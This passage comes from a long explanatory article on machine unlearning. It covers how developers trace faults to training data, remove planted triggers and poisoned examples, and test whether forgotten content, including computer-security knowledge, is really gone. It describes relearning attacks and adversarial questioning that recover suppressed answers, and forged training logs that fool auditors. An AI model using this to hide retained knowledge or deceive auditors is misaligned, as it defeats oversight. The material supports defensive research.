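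The data learned last was the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions were Qwen models unlearning with SimNPO. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 7.9 when the model had learned them first, making them about 2,700 times less likely, but by only 0.18, a factor of 1.2, when it had learned them last. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO made refusals more likely when the model had learned them last.

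The one-weight model may explain part of this. When the faulty 10 comes last, the weight is closer to 10, so the slope is gentler and the first step of gradient ascent moves the weight by 1.88 instead of 3.13. But this can't be the full explanation, because some Llama models with nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged during it.

This result is awkward for developers because gradient ascent and similar methods work most slowly soon after a fault appears, when a rollback takes the least work and the effect of a recent example is easiest to estimate.

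The order of training also affected whether a model forgot an unsafe answer or only one wording of it. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model with three billion weights two wordings of an unsafe answer to each of 40 requests, along with a refusal. They then made it unlearn one of the wordings. After four of the six training orders, only that wording became less likely. After the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. A developer who tested only the targeted wording would have judged the unlearning successful in all six cases.

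### Using more than the forget set

If the forget set is not enough, a method needs other information. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) extends the argument to any method that receives only the model and the forget set, whatever calculation it performs.

Two branches of a bank might each train a fraud detector that learns a single threshold, the smallest payment known to be fraudulent. One branch has frauds of £50, £60 and £900 in its records, and the other has only £50 and £900, so both detectors learn a threshold of £50. If the £50 payments turn out to be honest, the correct thresholds become £60 and £900. But the two models and deletion requests are identical, so no method that uses only the model and the request can give the right answer in both cases, because training discarded the other payments.

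The detector could keep more of its training data. Radić and colleagues prove that for such threshold models, the information about the training data that must be kept to support deleting up to m records grows in proportion to m, while ordinary learning keeps only one boundary point. A model that can forget on request may therefore have to memorise more, which is a drawback if the purpose is privacy. They also show that no forget-only method can give a useful uniform guarantee for a common kind of support vector machine. Cauwenberghs and Poggio could remove examples from such machines because their algorithm still had the other examples.

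Checkpoints saved during training can also help with unlearning, but existing methods don't benefit from them automatically. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) presents a checkpoint-based unlearning method that outperformed standard ones on the TOFU benchmark. When the researchers ran NPO and other standard methods on an earlier checkpoint and transferred the resulting change to the finished model, the results were usually worse than without the checkpoint.

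Some newer methods try to limit the damage instead of matching the retrained model. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that developers continue to fine-tune after unlearning, which can bring the forgotten content back. Earlier defences simulate this relearning and train the model to resist it, but a model may resist only because it has become bad at learning anything. The paper's method applies each simulated update to both the defended model and an undefended copy, then penalises differences between the two on the retain set. It does not penalise ordinary learning, which changes both models alike. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, this reduced the return of forgotten content after harmless fine-tuning by 9.9 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. When the copy did not receive the update, accuracy on new tasks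 fell below that of the original unlearning methods.

Tiwary and colleagues use the original model to draft every answer. Their system then checks whether the unlearned model assigns the draft a much lower probability than the original does. If so, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused the rejection. Across the eleven methods, this raised the average score for keeping other data from 0.63 to 0.96 when the model had to forget 20 authors. On a collection of news articles where the forget set was as large as the retain set, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.38, because the check also rejected correct answers about articles the model was supposed to keep.

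This is clearly suppression, since the model that writes the answers has never unlearned anything. It could suit a company that keeps its weights secret. Tiwary and colleagues warn that it would carry severe privacy risks for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker could use the differences between the two models to extract the data that somebody had asked to delete.

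## Can developers trace a fault to its training data and repair it?

Fast unlearning methods need a forget set, the training examples whose influence should be removed, but a developer with a faulty model usually starts with a complaint about what the model did. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but if a model gives a customer bad advice about a loan, any of millions of training examples could be responsible, and the responsible ones may not mention loans.

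### Estimating each example's influence

The developer could retrain the model once without each example and see which omission corrects the answer, but a million examples would require a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from the finished model. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 from robust statistics, which studies how a few odd data points can distort a result. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

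influence = gradient for the test case × H⁻¹ × gradient for the training example

The gradient for the training example describes how the loss on that example changes with the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the Hessian of the average training loss, estimates how the weights would shift without the example, similar to Guo and colleagues' Newton step. The gradient for the test case then converts that shift into a change in the loss on the answer under investigation. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of leaving this one out.

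Suppose the one-weight model trains on 10, 2 and 4, which gives the lowest total squared error at a weight of 5.33. A user then reports that the answer should be 3. The gradient for this test case is 2 × (5.33 − 3) = 4.67, the gradient for the faulty 10 is −9.33, and H is 2. The estimated effect of leaving out the 10 is 4.67 × 0.5 × (−9.33) ÷ 3, or about −7.3.

| Example left out | Estimated change in the loss | Actual change after retraining |
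|---|---|---|
| 10 (faulty) | −7.3 | −5.4 |
| 2 | +5.2 | +10.6 |
| 4 | +2.1 | +3.6 |

Only the 10 has a negative value, so the developer would correctly blame that example. The sizes of the values are inaccurate because the formula assumes that leaving out one example barely changes the weights, which is untrue when there are only three examples.

Like Guo and colleagues' proof, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of a network. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the standard mathematical fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving an example out of training.

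Scores for single examples can also miss the effect of a group. If the training data contain 50 copies of a bad document, omitting one copy changes almost nothing, so every copy may get a low score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise links poor results in language models to redundancy in the data.

For a language model, researchers have to approximate the inverse Hessian or omit it. GradSim omits it and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the inverse Hessian from how gradients vary together across the data. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

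### Learning from many training runs

A datamodel predicts a model's output from a list of the examples it trained on. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each one's output on the test case, and fit a formula to the results:

predicted output = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the subset contained that example and 0 if it did not. The matching w is the estimated effect of including the example, and b is a constant. Suppose spam filters are trained on different subsets, and a harmless email gets an average spam score of 0.9 from those trained with a certain mislabelled message and 0.6 from those trained without it. That message's w is then about 0.3.

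Because a datamodel measures the effects of real training runs, it doesn't need a Hessian or a fully trained network. But it needs so many runs that nobody could use it on a leading model's pretraining. Newer methods such as *STRIDE* (2026) also work from changes to subsets of the data, but look for a few examples that explain the results.

Researchers also retrain models on random subsets to check the predictions of cheaper methods, as Ilyas and Engstrom did.

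### Tracing in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training examples that taught a model a grammatical pattern or a fact. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that contained a certain pattern or supported certain facts. If only the first model learned the pattern or facts, the removed sentences were probably the source. The researchers then counted how many of the ten sentences that influence functions scored highest were among those removed.

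For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the sentences that influence methods scored highly contained the same pattern. The best result was 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn the reflexive. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tasks.

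These results came from comparing the scores for a correct sentence and an incorrect version of it. A developer investigating a complaint may have only one answer to work from, and for two of the four patterns the correct sentence alone was not enough.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. The model trained on all the text had learned about 113 of the 601 facts that appeared often enough, and the model trained without the supporting sentences lost only 52 of them. It may have inferred the others from related facts. So even if a developer deletes every sentence supporting a false claim, the retrained model could still make it.

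Results from larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Repeating all of Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,500 at $2 an hour. They kept the cost down by scoring a sample of 5 million sentences. Computing the gradient for an example takes about as much computation as training on it once, so scoring a leading model's entire pretraining data could cost nearly as much as pretraining it. Developers would do better to narrow the search first, for instance to the data from one stage of post-training. They can use software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) instead of writing the code themselves.

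The developer also has to choose a method for estimating the influence of training examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark, DATE-LM, in which no single method was best at all three tasks of selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in several studies, influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. A high influence score is therefore a reason to inspect an example, but the developer needs a retraining test to show that the example caused the fault.

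### Starting from one wrong answer

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can start from a single affected case, such as a photograph that an image classifier gets wrong because somebody planted faulty training images.

Ordinary influence scores flag far too many images as faulty. In a test with 50,000 training images, one such method, a refined version of K-FAC, had to flag about 17,000 images to find all 500 faulty ones. Delta-Influence found the same 500 by flagging about 3,800.

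The method first scores how much each training image influenced the wrong answer. Then it changes the test case by giving the photograph a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and calculates the scores again. The faulty images lose much of their influence because the altered case no longer fits what the model learned from them. The scores of good images show no consistent change. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags the images whose scores drop sharply nearly every time.

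Li and colleagues retrained the classifier without the flagged images. They tested three kinds of planted fault in each of two image collections, and the fault's success rate fell below 5% in all six cases. The next best detection methods achieved this in three cases. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

The method sometimes worked without finding most of the tampered images. In one case, it found only 97 of 500, yet retraining without the flagged images removed the fault completely. When the researchers removed the other 403 instead, the fault still occurred every time. This suggests that developers should look for the examples that cause the harm, which may be only a fraction of the tampered ones.

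More complaints also help developers find the faulty training data. In a test with larger photographs, 49% of the flagged images were faulty when the search started from one affected case, and 67% when it started from five. Starting from a known faulty training image was less reliable, and in one of two tests it left the fault fully intact.

Even the improved method flags many images that did not cause the fault, so the repair has to tolerate these errors. Retraining worked despite them, and so did continuing to train the old model on the unflagged images. Methods that push the model away from flagged examples, or shrink the weights associated with them, made the model less accurate.

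Delta-Influence relies on the fact that image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels and that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after blurring. Li and colleagues did not test the method on language models, which do not choose their answers from a fixed list.

### Repairing with only part of the faulty data

A search will often miss some of the faulty examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave the resulting problem its name. Corrective unlearning means undoing the harm of faulty data when a developer has found only part of them. The fraction found is α:

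α = faulty examples found ÷ all faulty examples

If a developer carefully inspects a random tenth of her data, she can expect to find about a tenth of the faulty examples (α ≈ 0.1). Goel and colleagues assume that the examples found are a random sample of the faulty ones. Examples found by tracing a complaint may be less representative.

Developers judge a repair by the model's accuracy on the inputs that the fault affects, measured against the correct labels, and by its accuracy on all other inputs, which should not fall. A repair can succeed even if traces of the faulty data remain in the weights, because nobody has asked for proof that the data was deleted.

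When developers have found only some of the faulty examples, retraining on the remaining data is no longer the standard to aim for. That data still contains the examples they missed, so a method that perfectly imitated retraining could reproduce the fault.

Goel and colleagues planted a trigger, a small mark that made the model choose a particular wrong class, in 1% of the training images for two classifiers. Removing 80% of the faulty images and retraining did not cure the fault. In CIFAR-10, that left 100 faulty images among 49,600, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' evidence that a small number of planted examples can be enough to create a fault.

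In another test, they swapped some labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Here retraining helped steadily more as α rose. But none of the methods they tried could repair both faults when much of the faulty data was missing.

### Shrinking the responsible weights

Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method by Foster and colleagues, did much better against the trigger. It looks for weights that matter far more to the faulty examples found than to the training data as a whole. A weight's importance is roughly the average of its squared gradient. When the ratio of the two importances exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the weight:

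new weight = old weight × λ × (importance for all data ÷ importance for the faulty examples)

The developer chooses λ, and the method never makes a weight larger. Suppose a weight's importance is 80 for the faulty examples and 2 for all the data. The ratio is 40, which is above a threshold of 10, so the method shrinks the weight. With a λ of 1, the weight shrinks to 1/40, or 2.5%, of its old value. The method does no further training on the retain set, so the model cannot relearn the fault from the faulty examples hidden there.

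With only 10% of the faulty images, the method removed the trigger's effect. But it reduced accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 3.3 for CIFAR-100, and it did nothing to correct the swapped labels.

Goel and colleagues looked at the importance ratios to find out why. A few weights had extreme ratios for the trigger, some around 800, while no ratio for the swapped labels reached 200. A model can apparently store a simple trigger in a few weights, but confusion between cats and dogs involves many weights that the model also needs for other tasks.

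*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced the damage. It makes extreme values less common in the importance estimate, because a wrong estimate can make the method shrink a weight the model needs. It also uses stronger and stronger settings until the model no longer gives the planted answer on the faulty examples that were found, which gives the developer a rough stopping point.

The researchers poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the data and gave Potion anywhere from one to all of the poisoned examples. Potion healed 93.72% of the poison, meaning the model gave the correct class despite the trigger. Selective Synaptic Dampening healed 83.41%, and full retraining healed 40.68%. On average, Potion lowered accuracy on other pictures by 1.41 percentage points, while Selective Synaptic Dampening lowered it by 5.68.

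### Faults with and without a pattern

Potion's advantage disappears when the faulty examples have less in common. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) classifies faults by α and by regularity, or how much the faulty examples resemble one another. Regularity is low for random labelling mistakes, medium for labels swapped between two classes, and high for images with the same trigger.

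The harm that undiscovered examples can do depends on whether they share a pattern. A few images with the same trigger can teach the model a rule that it applies to every picture with that trigger. If a photograph of a frog is mislabelled as a ship, the model may memorise the mistake, but the mistake has little effect on how it classifies other photographs. Finding half of the random mistakes therefore prevents about half the harm, while finding half of the triggered images may prevent almost none.

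The table gives average results for an image classifier with 1,000 faulty training images, across the three kinds of fault and values of α from 10% to 100%.

| Repair | Correct answers on faulty images | Correct answers on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion damaged the model badly when the fault had no simple pattern. REM did better because it moves the fault into new neurons that can be deleted. The developer adds these neurons to the finished network and uses NPO to make the original part unlearn the faulty examples. She then trains on all the data again to restore accuracy. During this training, all the known faulty examples share one path through the new neurons, while each of the other examples uses a random path. The shared path learns the fault,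 and at the end she deletes all the new neurons. REM resembles gradient routing, except that developers can use it after finding the fault.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports successful repairs when 10% of the faulty data had been found. Its method, RELOAD, works only if the developer saved the gradient for the whole training set at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the retain set gives the gradient for the forget set, even if the developer has already deleted those records. RELOAD uses the result for one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, and fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

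In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) tested 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that how well a method removed the effects of poisoned data depended heavily on the kind of poisoning. A developer who knows that her data are faulty, but not how, could easily choose a method that makes the model worse.

### Repairing without the training data

Sometimes a developer has a faulty model but not the data it was trained on, perhaps because her company bought the model. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair for such cases, called CUTS. The developer has to know the type of fault and make a small set of new examples with the same fault. For instance, if the model misreads any picture with a certain mark, she adds that mark to pictures of her own.

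She then fine-tunes a copy of the model on these examples, which makes the fault worse, and subtracts the difference as a task vector, scaled by a number a:

repaired weights = faulty weights − a × (worsened weights − faulty weights)

If a weight rises from 5.0 to 5.6 in the worsened copy and a is 2, the repair subtracts twice the 0.6 increase from the original weight, giving 3.8. To remove a trigger, the developer picks the smallest a at which no more than 1% of the marked pictures still produce the planted answer.

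Mozafari and colleagues report that this almost eliminated planted triggers in image classifiers, with little loss of accuracy, and restored much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Like other task vectors, this one can also remove useful skills.

A developer must know what triggers a fault to make the examples this method needs, so it suits faults that she can reproduce at will.

### When the developer has found everything

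Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example. Retraining from scratch is again the right reference, and the methods only had to match its results with less computation. Each could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which would still be a lot for a large model.

The researchers used a ResNet-18 image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Some of the poison lowered overall accuracy, and some caused errors on particular inputs. They also added harmless random noise to some examples to test whether any trace of it remained in the model. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison.

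The next table gives results for the classifier after 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of its training data, had lowered its general accuracy.

| Repair | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.2% |
| Further training on the retain set | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last three layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last three layers only | 43.3% |
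| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |

SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance across its ten classes, and both repairs to the last layers gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged.

Further training nearly matched full retraining here, but it typically failed against the poison aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent was somewhat effective against that poison in the classifier, but it lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

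Adding random noise to each step of further training worked on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. It removed much of the trace left by the noisy images, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 87.3%, compared with 89.9% after retraining. With 2.5% of the film reviews poisoned, the same method reduced GPT-2's accuracy to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

Selective Synaptic Dampening also failed to remove the noise from the classifier, even when given every poisoned image. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their results differ from those of Goel and colleagues because they used a poison designed to be harder to remove than a simple trigger.

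### Why the poison stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so an unlearning method with a small compute budget cannot move them all the way back. They tested this on a simple classifier built on ResNet-18 features and found that removing 384 poisoned examples required a much larger change in the weights than removing 384 random clean ones.

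The other explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean examples do not affect. Suppose a model has two weights, A and B, and clean examples depend only on A. The poison has changed B from 0 to 3. For every clean example, the slope of the loss with respect to B is zero, so B will stay at 3 however long the developer trains on clean data. An input that uses B will still trigger the fault.

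In a linear regression test, clean data pushed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that would have undone the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that a full repair has to use the poisoned examples. Gradient ascent uses them, but it gives no indication of when B has returned to 0.

Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits Bae and colleagues' finding that an example's effect lasts longest where the loss is nearly flat. But the tests used linear models, whose correct weights researchers can calculate, so the results don't show how much either factor contributes in a deep network.

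Li and colleagues had more success with further training, which removed faults almost as well as retraining once Delta-Influence had flagged the harmful images. One of their planted faults was of a type that further training failed to remove in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different training settings, which may explain why their results differ. A published repair may therefore not work with a developer's own settings.

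### Which faults developers can repair

A developer who has found all the faulty data can repair the model by retraining it, if she can afford to and accepts that the new model will need new tests. If she has a good test for the fault, a cheaper method is worth trying first. She won't have such a test for a planted trigger she has never seen.

A developer who has found only part of the faulty data should try to work out what the examples have in common. If they share a trigger, she should use a method such as Potion or REM. If they are scattered labelling mistakes, retraining without the ones she has found will help at least somewhat.

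She could also use the examples she has found to search for the rest, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the fault is subtle and the examples are few. Their tests had only 500 poisoned images in total, far fewer than the 3,072 numbers that describe each image.

A fault is hardest to repair when the developer knows only the wrong behavior it causes. Delta-Influence shows that a developer can sometimes repair a small image classifier starting from a single wrong answer. For a language model, she may learn more by testing saved checkpoints to find when the fault appeared. If it is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, she needs to search only the data used between them, and she can return to the earlier checkpoint while she looks.

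This works less well for a habit that grows slowly, as the goblins did. Experiments in which only some of the faulty data had been found offer little guidance here, because they mostly used image classifiers. Each picture has a correct label that can be restored, but a flattering answer does not, and a developer may not be able to tell which of a million friendly answers in the training data were faulty.

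## How can anyone check that the data's influence is gone?

A developer who retrains a model from scratch without the data can cite that procedure as proof that the data's influence is gone. After fast unlearning, she has to rely on measurements of the changed model. Researchers use five main kinds of check. Models often pass the weaker ones while retaining much of the content that unlearning was meant to remove.

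### Wrong answers on the forget set

The quickest check is to ask the model about the material it was meant to forget and count the wrong answers, but a model that has become worse at everything would also pass. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reported tests on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and found that several methods achieved high forgetting scores only by making the model much less useful.

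The format of the questions matters too. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed answers back to first place.

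When the forget set contains errors, unlearning should restore correct answers rather than produce wrong ones. Suppose a model learned the correct date of a treaty and later trained on documents that gave a false one. The benchmark in *RESTOR: Knowledge Recovery in Machine Unlearning* tests whether the model gives the answers it would have given if it had never trained on the false documents. A model that can no longer give any date has lost the correct date along with the false one.

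### Comparison with a retrained model

TOFU's main measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the chosen authors. It starts with a "truth ratio" for each question about those authors:

truth ratio = average probability of wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.20 and the wrong ones average 0.02, the ratio is 0.1, and the model has evidently learned the fact. A ratio near 1 means that the model gives the correct answer about the same probability as the average wrong one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistical test then compares all the ratios from the unlearned model with all those from the retrained one. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 0 means that the test detects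 a difference between the models.

A high value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with few questions can miss large differences. With TOFU's 40 questions about two authors, 45% of one model's ratios could fall below 0.5, compared with 70% of the other's, and the difference would still not reach the usual threshold. The gap has to be about 30 percentage points to reach it. With 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of about 10 points is enough.

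Measuring forget quality also requires a model retrained without the data. Researchers can use the measure to compare unlearning methods on small problems, but a developer who had already retrained her own model would release the retrained version.

### Membership inference

Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, so the simplest membership inference attack counts any text with a loss below a set threshold as training data. Better attacks account for some text being easy for any model to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.2 on a customer's letter, while a similar model that wasn't trained on the letter has a loss of 2.9. The letter was probably in the first model's training data. If both models have a loss of 0.8 on a standard greeting, the tester can't tell whether the greeting was in the training data.

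After successful unlearning, the forgotten records should look like records the model has never seen. Some methods go too far. If gradient ascent raises the loss on the customer's letter to 9, the letter stands out again, this time because its loss is unusually high. Tiwary and colleagues point out that this is also a leak, because signs that a record was deleted are evidence that it was once in the training data.

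A membership inference attack that does no better than guessing may just be weak. Such attacks also test for individual records, whereas a developer repairing a fault cares about the records' combined effect. For example, a million thumbs-up ratings could still make a model flatter its users even if no single rating left a recognisable trace.

### Asking in a different way

Most of the checks so far involve asking each question once, in plain words. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a joint study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone keeps trying to extract the information. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, on facts about TOFU's fictional authors, then tried six unlearning methods on it. Two of the methods added material to the model's input instead of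 changing its weights. With 20 authors to forget, neither had a forget quality above 0.006.

The other four methods fine-tuned the model. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO (a variant that also rewards plausible alternative answers) had a forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 for every size of forget set. The researchers then used a second language model to question the four models about two forgotten authors, changing its approach whenever it failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as recovered content.

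| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Tests that recovered content |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents this as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The gap is probably real, but the percentages are less certain than they look. One of the researchers checked ten of the responses by hand and found that the automatic judge was wrong on three. In one of these, the model had invented professions for an author's parents, and the judge scored the incorrect answer 0.739.

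Some of the facts are also easy to guess. In the paper's leading example, the model correctly says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him might well say the same. The researchers give a recovery rate for the model before unlearning but not for one that never learned about the authors, so we can't tell how much of the 72.8% comes from guesses and judging errors. Luck does not explain every answer, though, since one model named the French literary prize that the invented author had won, and another repeated a whole sentence from its training data.

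Translating the questions alone revealed much less. Across seven other languages, 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leaks, though Gupta and colleagues used a different measure here, so the two rates are not directly comparable. They also found that knowing which questions exposed one model did little to predict which would expose another. Correlations between methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, so a list of questions that worked on one unlearned model may be of little use on the next.

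Even asking the same question repeatedly can change the result. Researchers often test models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, while released products usually choose among the likely words at random. If an unlearned model gives the forgotten fact 5% of the time and otherwise answers "I don't know", greedy decoding would never reveal the fact, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 random answers would. *Leak@k* measures this risk for any number of answers, k, and reports that almost all existing unlearning methods fail the test on three benchmarks, including TOFU.

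### A little further training

No list of questions can show that a model retains none of the forgotten content. For a stronger check, testers can train the model briefly and measure whether the content comes back faster than it could have been learned from scratch. But if they train the model on the forgotten facts, they may be teaching it those facts again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection to several published tests and adds that results vary a lot from task to task.

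Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely avoids the problem:

1. They choose facts that cannot be worked out from one another, and divide them into two groups.
2. They make the model unlearn both groups.
3. They fine-tune it on the first group only.
4. They test it on the second.

One way to check is to split the unlearned data into two groups, retrain the model on the first, and test it on the second. If the model had lost the second group, training on the first would not bring it back. In experiments, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the content must still have been in the weights.

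Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about computer security. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and the further training raised it to 54.6%.

They trace the problem to the model's internal activity, which varies a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning methods mostly change the few dominant directions. Further training changes the same ones, and often reverses more than 90% of the effect. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that training undoes along one direction is:

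recovered share ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × training steps)

Here c is a constant. If c times the number of steps is 1, a direction with a variance of 3 recovers 95% of its original activity, while one with a variance of 0.03 recovers only 3%. So Xiao and colleagues leave the dominant directions out of the forget loss, which pushes the unlearning into the minor directions.

By itself, this barely helped RMU, whose accuracy after further training was still 53.9%. It worked much better when combined with a different forget loss and an earlier technique that removes the dominant directions from each update. Further training then raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and the model lost little general knowledge. This is progress, but the result applies to only one amount of one kind of training. Such a test can show that a method failed to remove the content, but it can't prove that the content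 is gone, because longer or different training might still bring it back.

A small recovery can also mean that there was little to recover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model the same amount of further training after unlearning. A variant of RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on biology questions from 69.8% to 26.9%, and further training then restored 30 percentage points on average across biology and computer security. The same method barely affected Zephyr-7B, whose biology accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.9%, so further training restored just 1.2 points.

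### Why weights and training logs are not proof

All these checks look for traces of the data, and finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Inspecting the weights directly may not settle the question either, because different data can produce the same weights, as Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) builds on this point to make a broader argument about what anyone can verify.

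Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and many batches have nearly the same average. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and trains on a batch with targets of 10 and 2. The average target is 6, and the weight moves halfway to it, to 3. A batch with targets of 5 and 7 would also have moved the weight to 3, so no one can tell from the weight whether the faulty 10 was in the batch.

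This is a problem for any definition that counts a model as unlearned when its weights are close to ones that training without the forget set could produce. The original model, with a weight of 3, already meets that standard, so its developer could satisfy a deletion request without changing the model.

A training log does not prove that the data's influence is gone either. A developer could save every checkpoint and record which examples she used at each step, so that an auditor can repeat the steps and compare the results. But she could also falsify the log. If a step simply averaged its examples, for instance, she could replace "10 and 2" with "5 and 7", and the auditor would get the same result and accept the false record. He cannot insist on an exact match, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

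Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitutes that left out the chosen image and still reproduced the recorded weights with an error of about 0.000001. Larger batches made this easier because each example has less effect on the average. They tested individual steps, not a whole training run, and they accept that a stricter check might catch their substitutes. It is not yet known how well this would work for a large language model.

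They conclude that a developer can only claim to have followed a particular procedure, and that an auditor has to verify the procedure. This also applies to methods with mathematical guarantees. SISA removes a record exactly only if the developer retrains the right shard, and a certificate of removal guarantees nothing if the developer never ran the certified algorithm.

### Making unlearning auditable

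Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer supplies a cryptographic proof that a specified program ran on specified data. An auditor can check the proof without trusting the developer's log. The proof would rule out the substituted batches but would cover only the records that somebody listed. If a copy of the deleted letter remained in the data under another name, the proof would be valid and the letter would still affect the model.

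Other proposals have people plant recognisable marks in their data before training, then test whether the model still responds to the marks after deletion. Both approaches require preparation. If someone learns only after release that a model was trained on her photographs, she has no mark to look for.

A dishonest provider can deceive a check that relies only on outputs, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. They propose comparing the internal activity of the original and unlearned models instead. Their method looks at how this activity has changed for the examples the model was supposed to forget, for instance whether they activate different neurons or have different nearest neighbours. It makes the same comparison for similar examples the model was supposed to keep, so that a change across the whole model does not count as unlearning.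 On image classifiers, the method was correct 98.9% of the time for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images.

The auditor needs to run both models and observe their internal activity, but does not need the weights or training logs. The main weakness is that internal activity can change without the data's influence being removed. RMU is designed to scramble the activity on forgotten text, so it would presumably do well on a version of this check for language models, even though further training restores most of the content.

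Tiwary and colleagues want the provider to produce evidence for each request. She compares how probable the original and unlearned models find the same answer:

gap = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability in the original model − log probability in the unlearned model)

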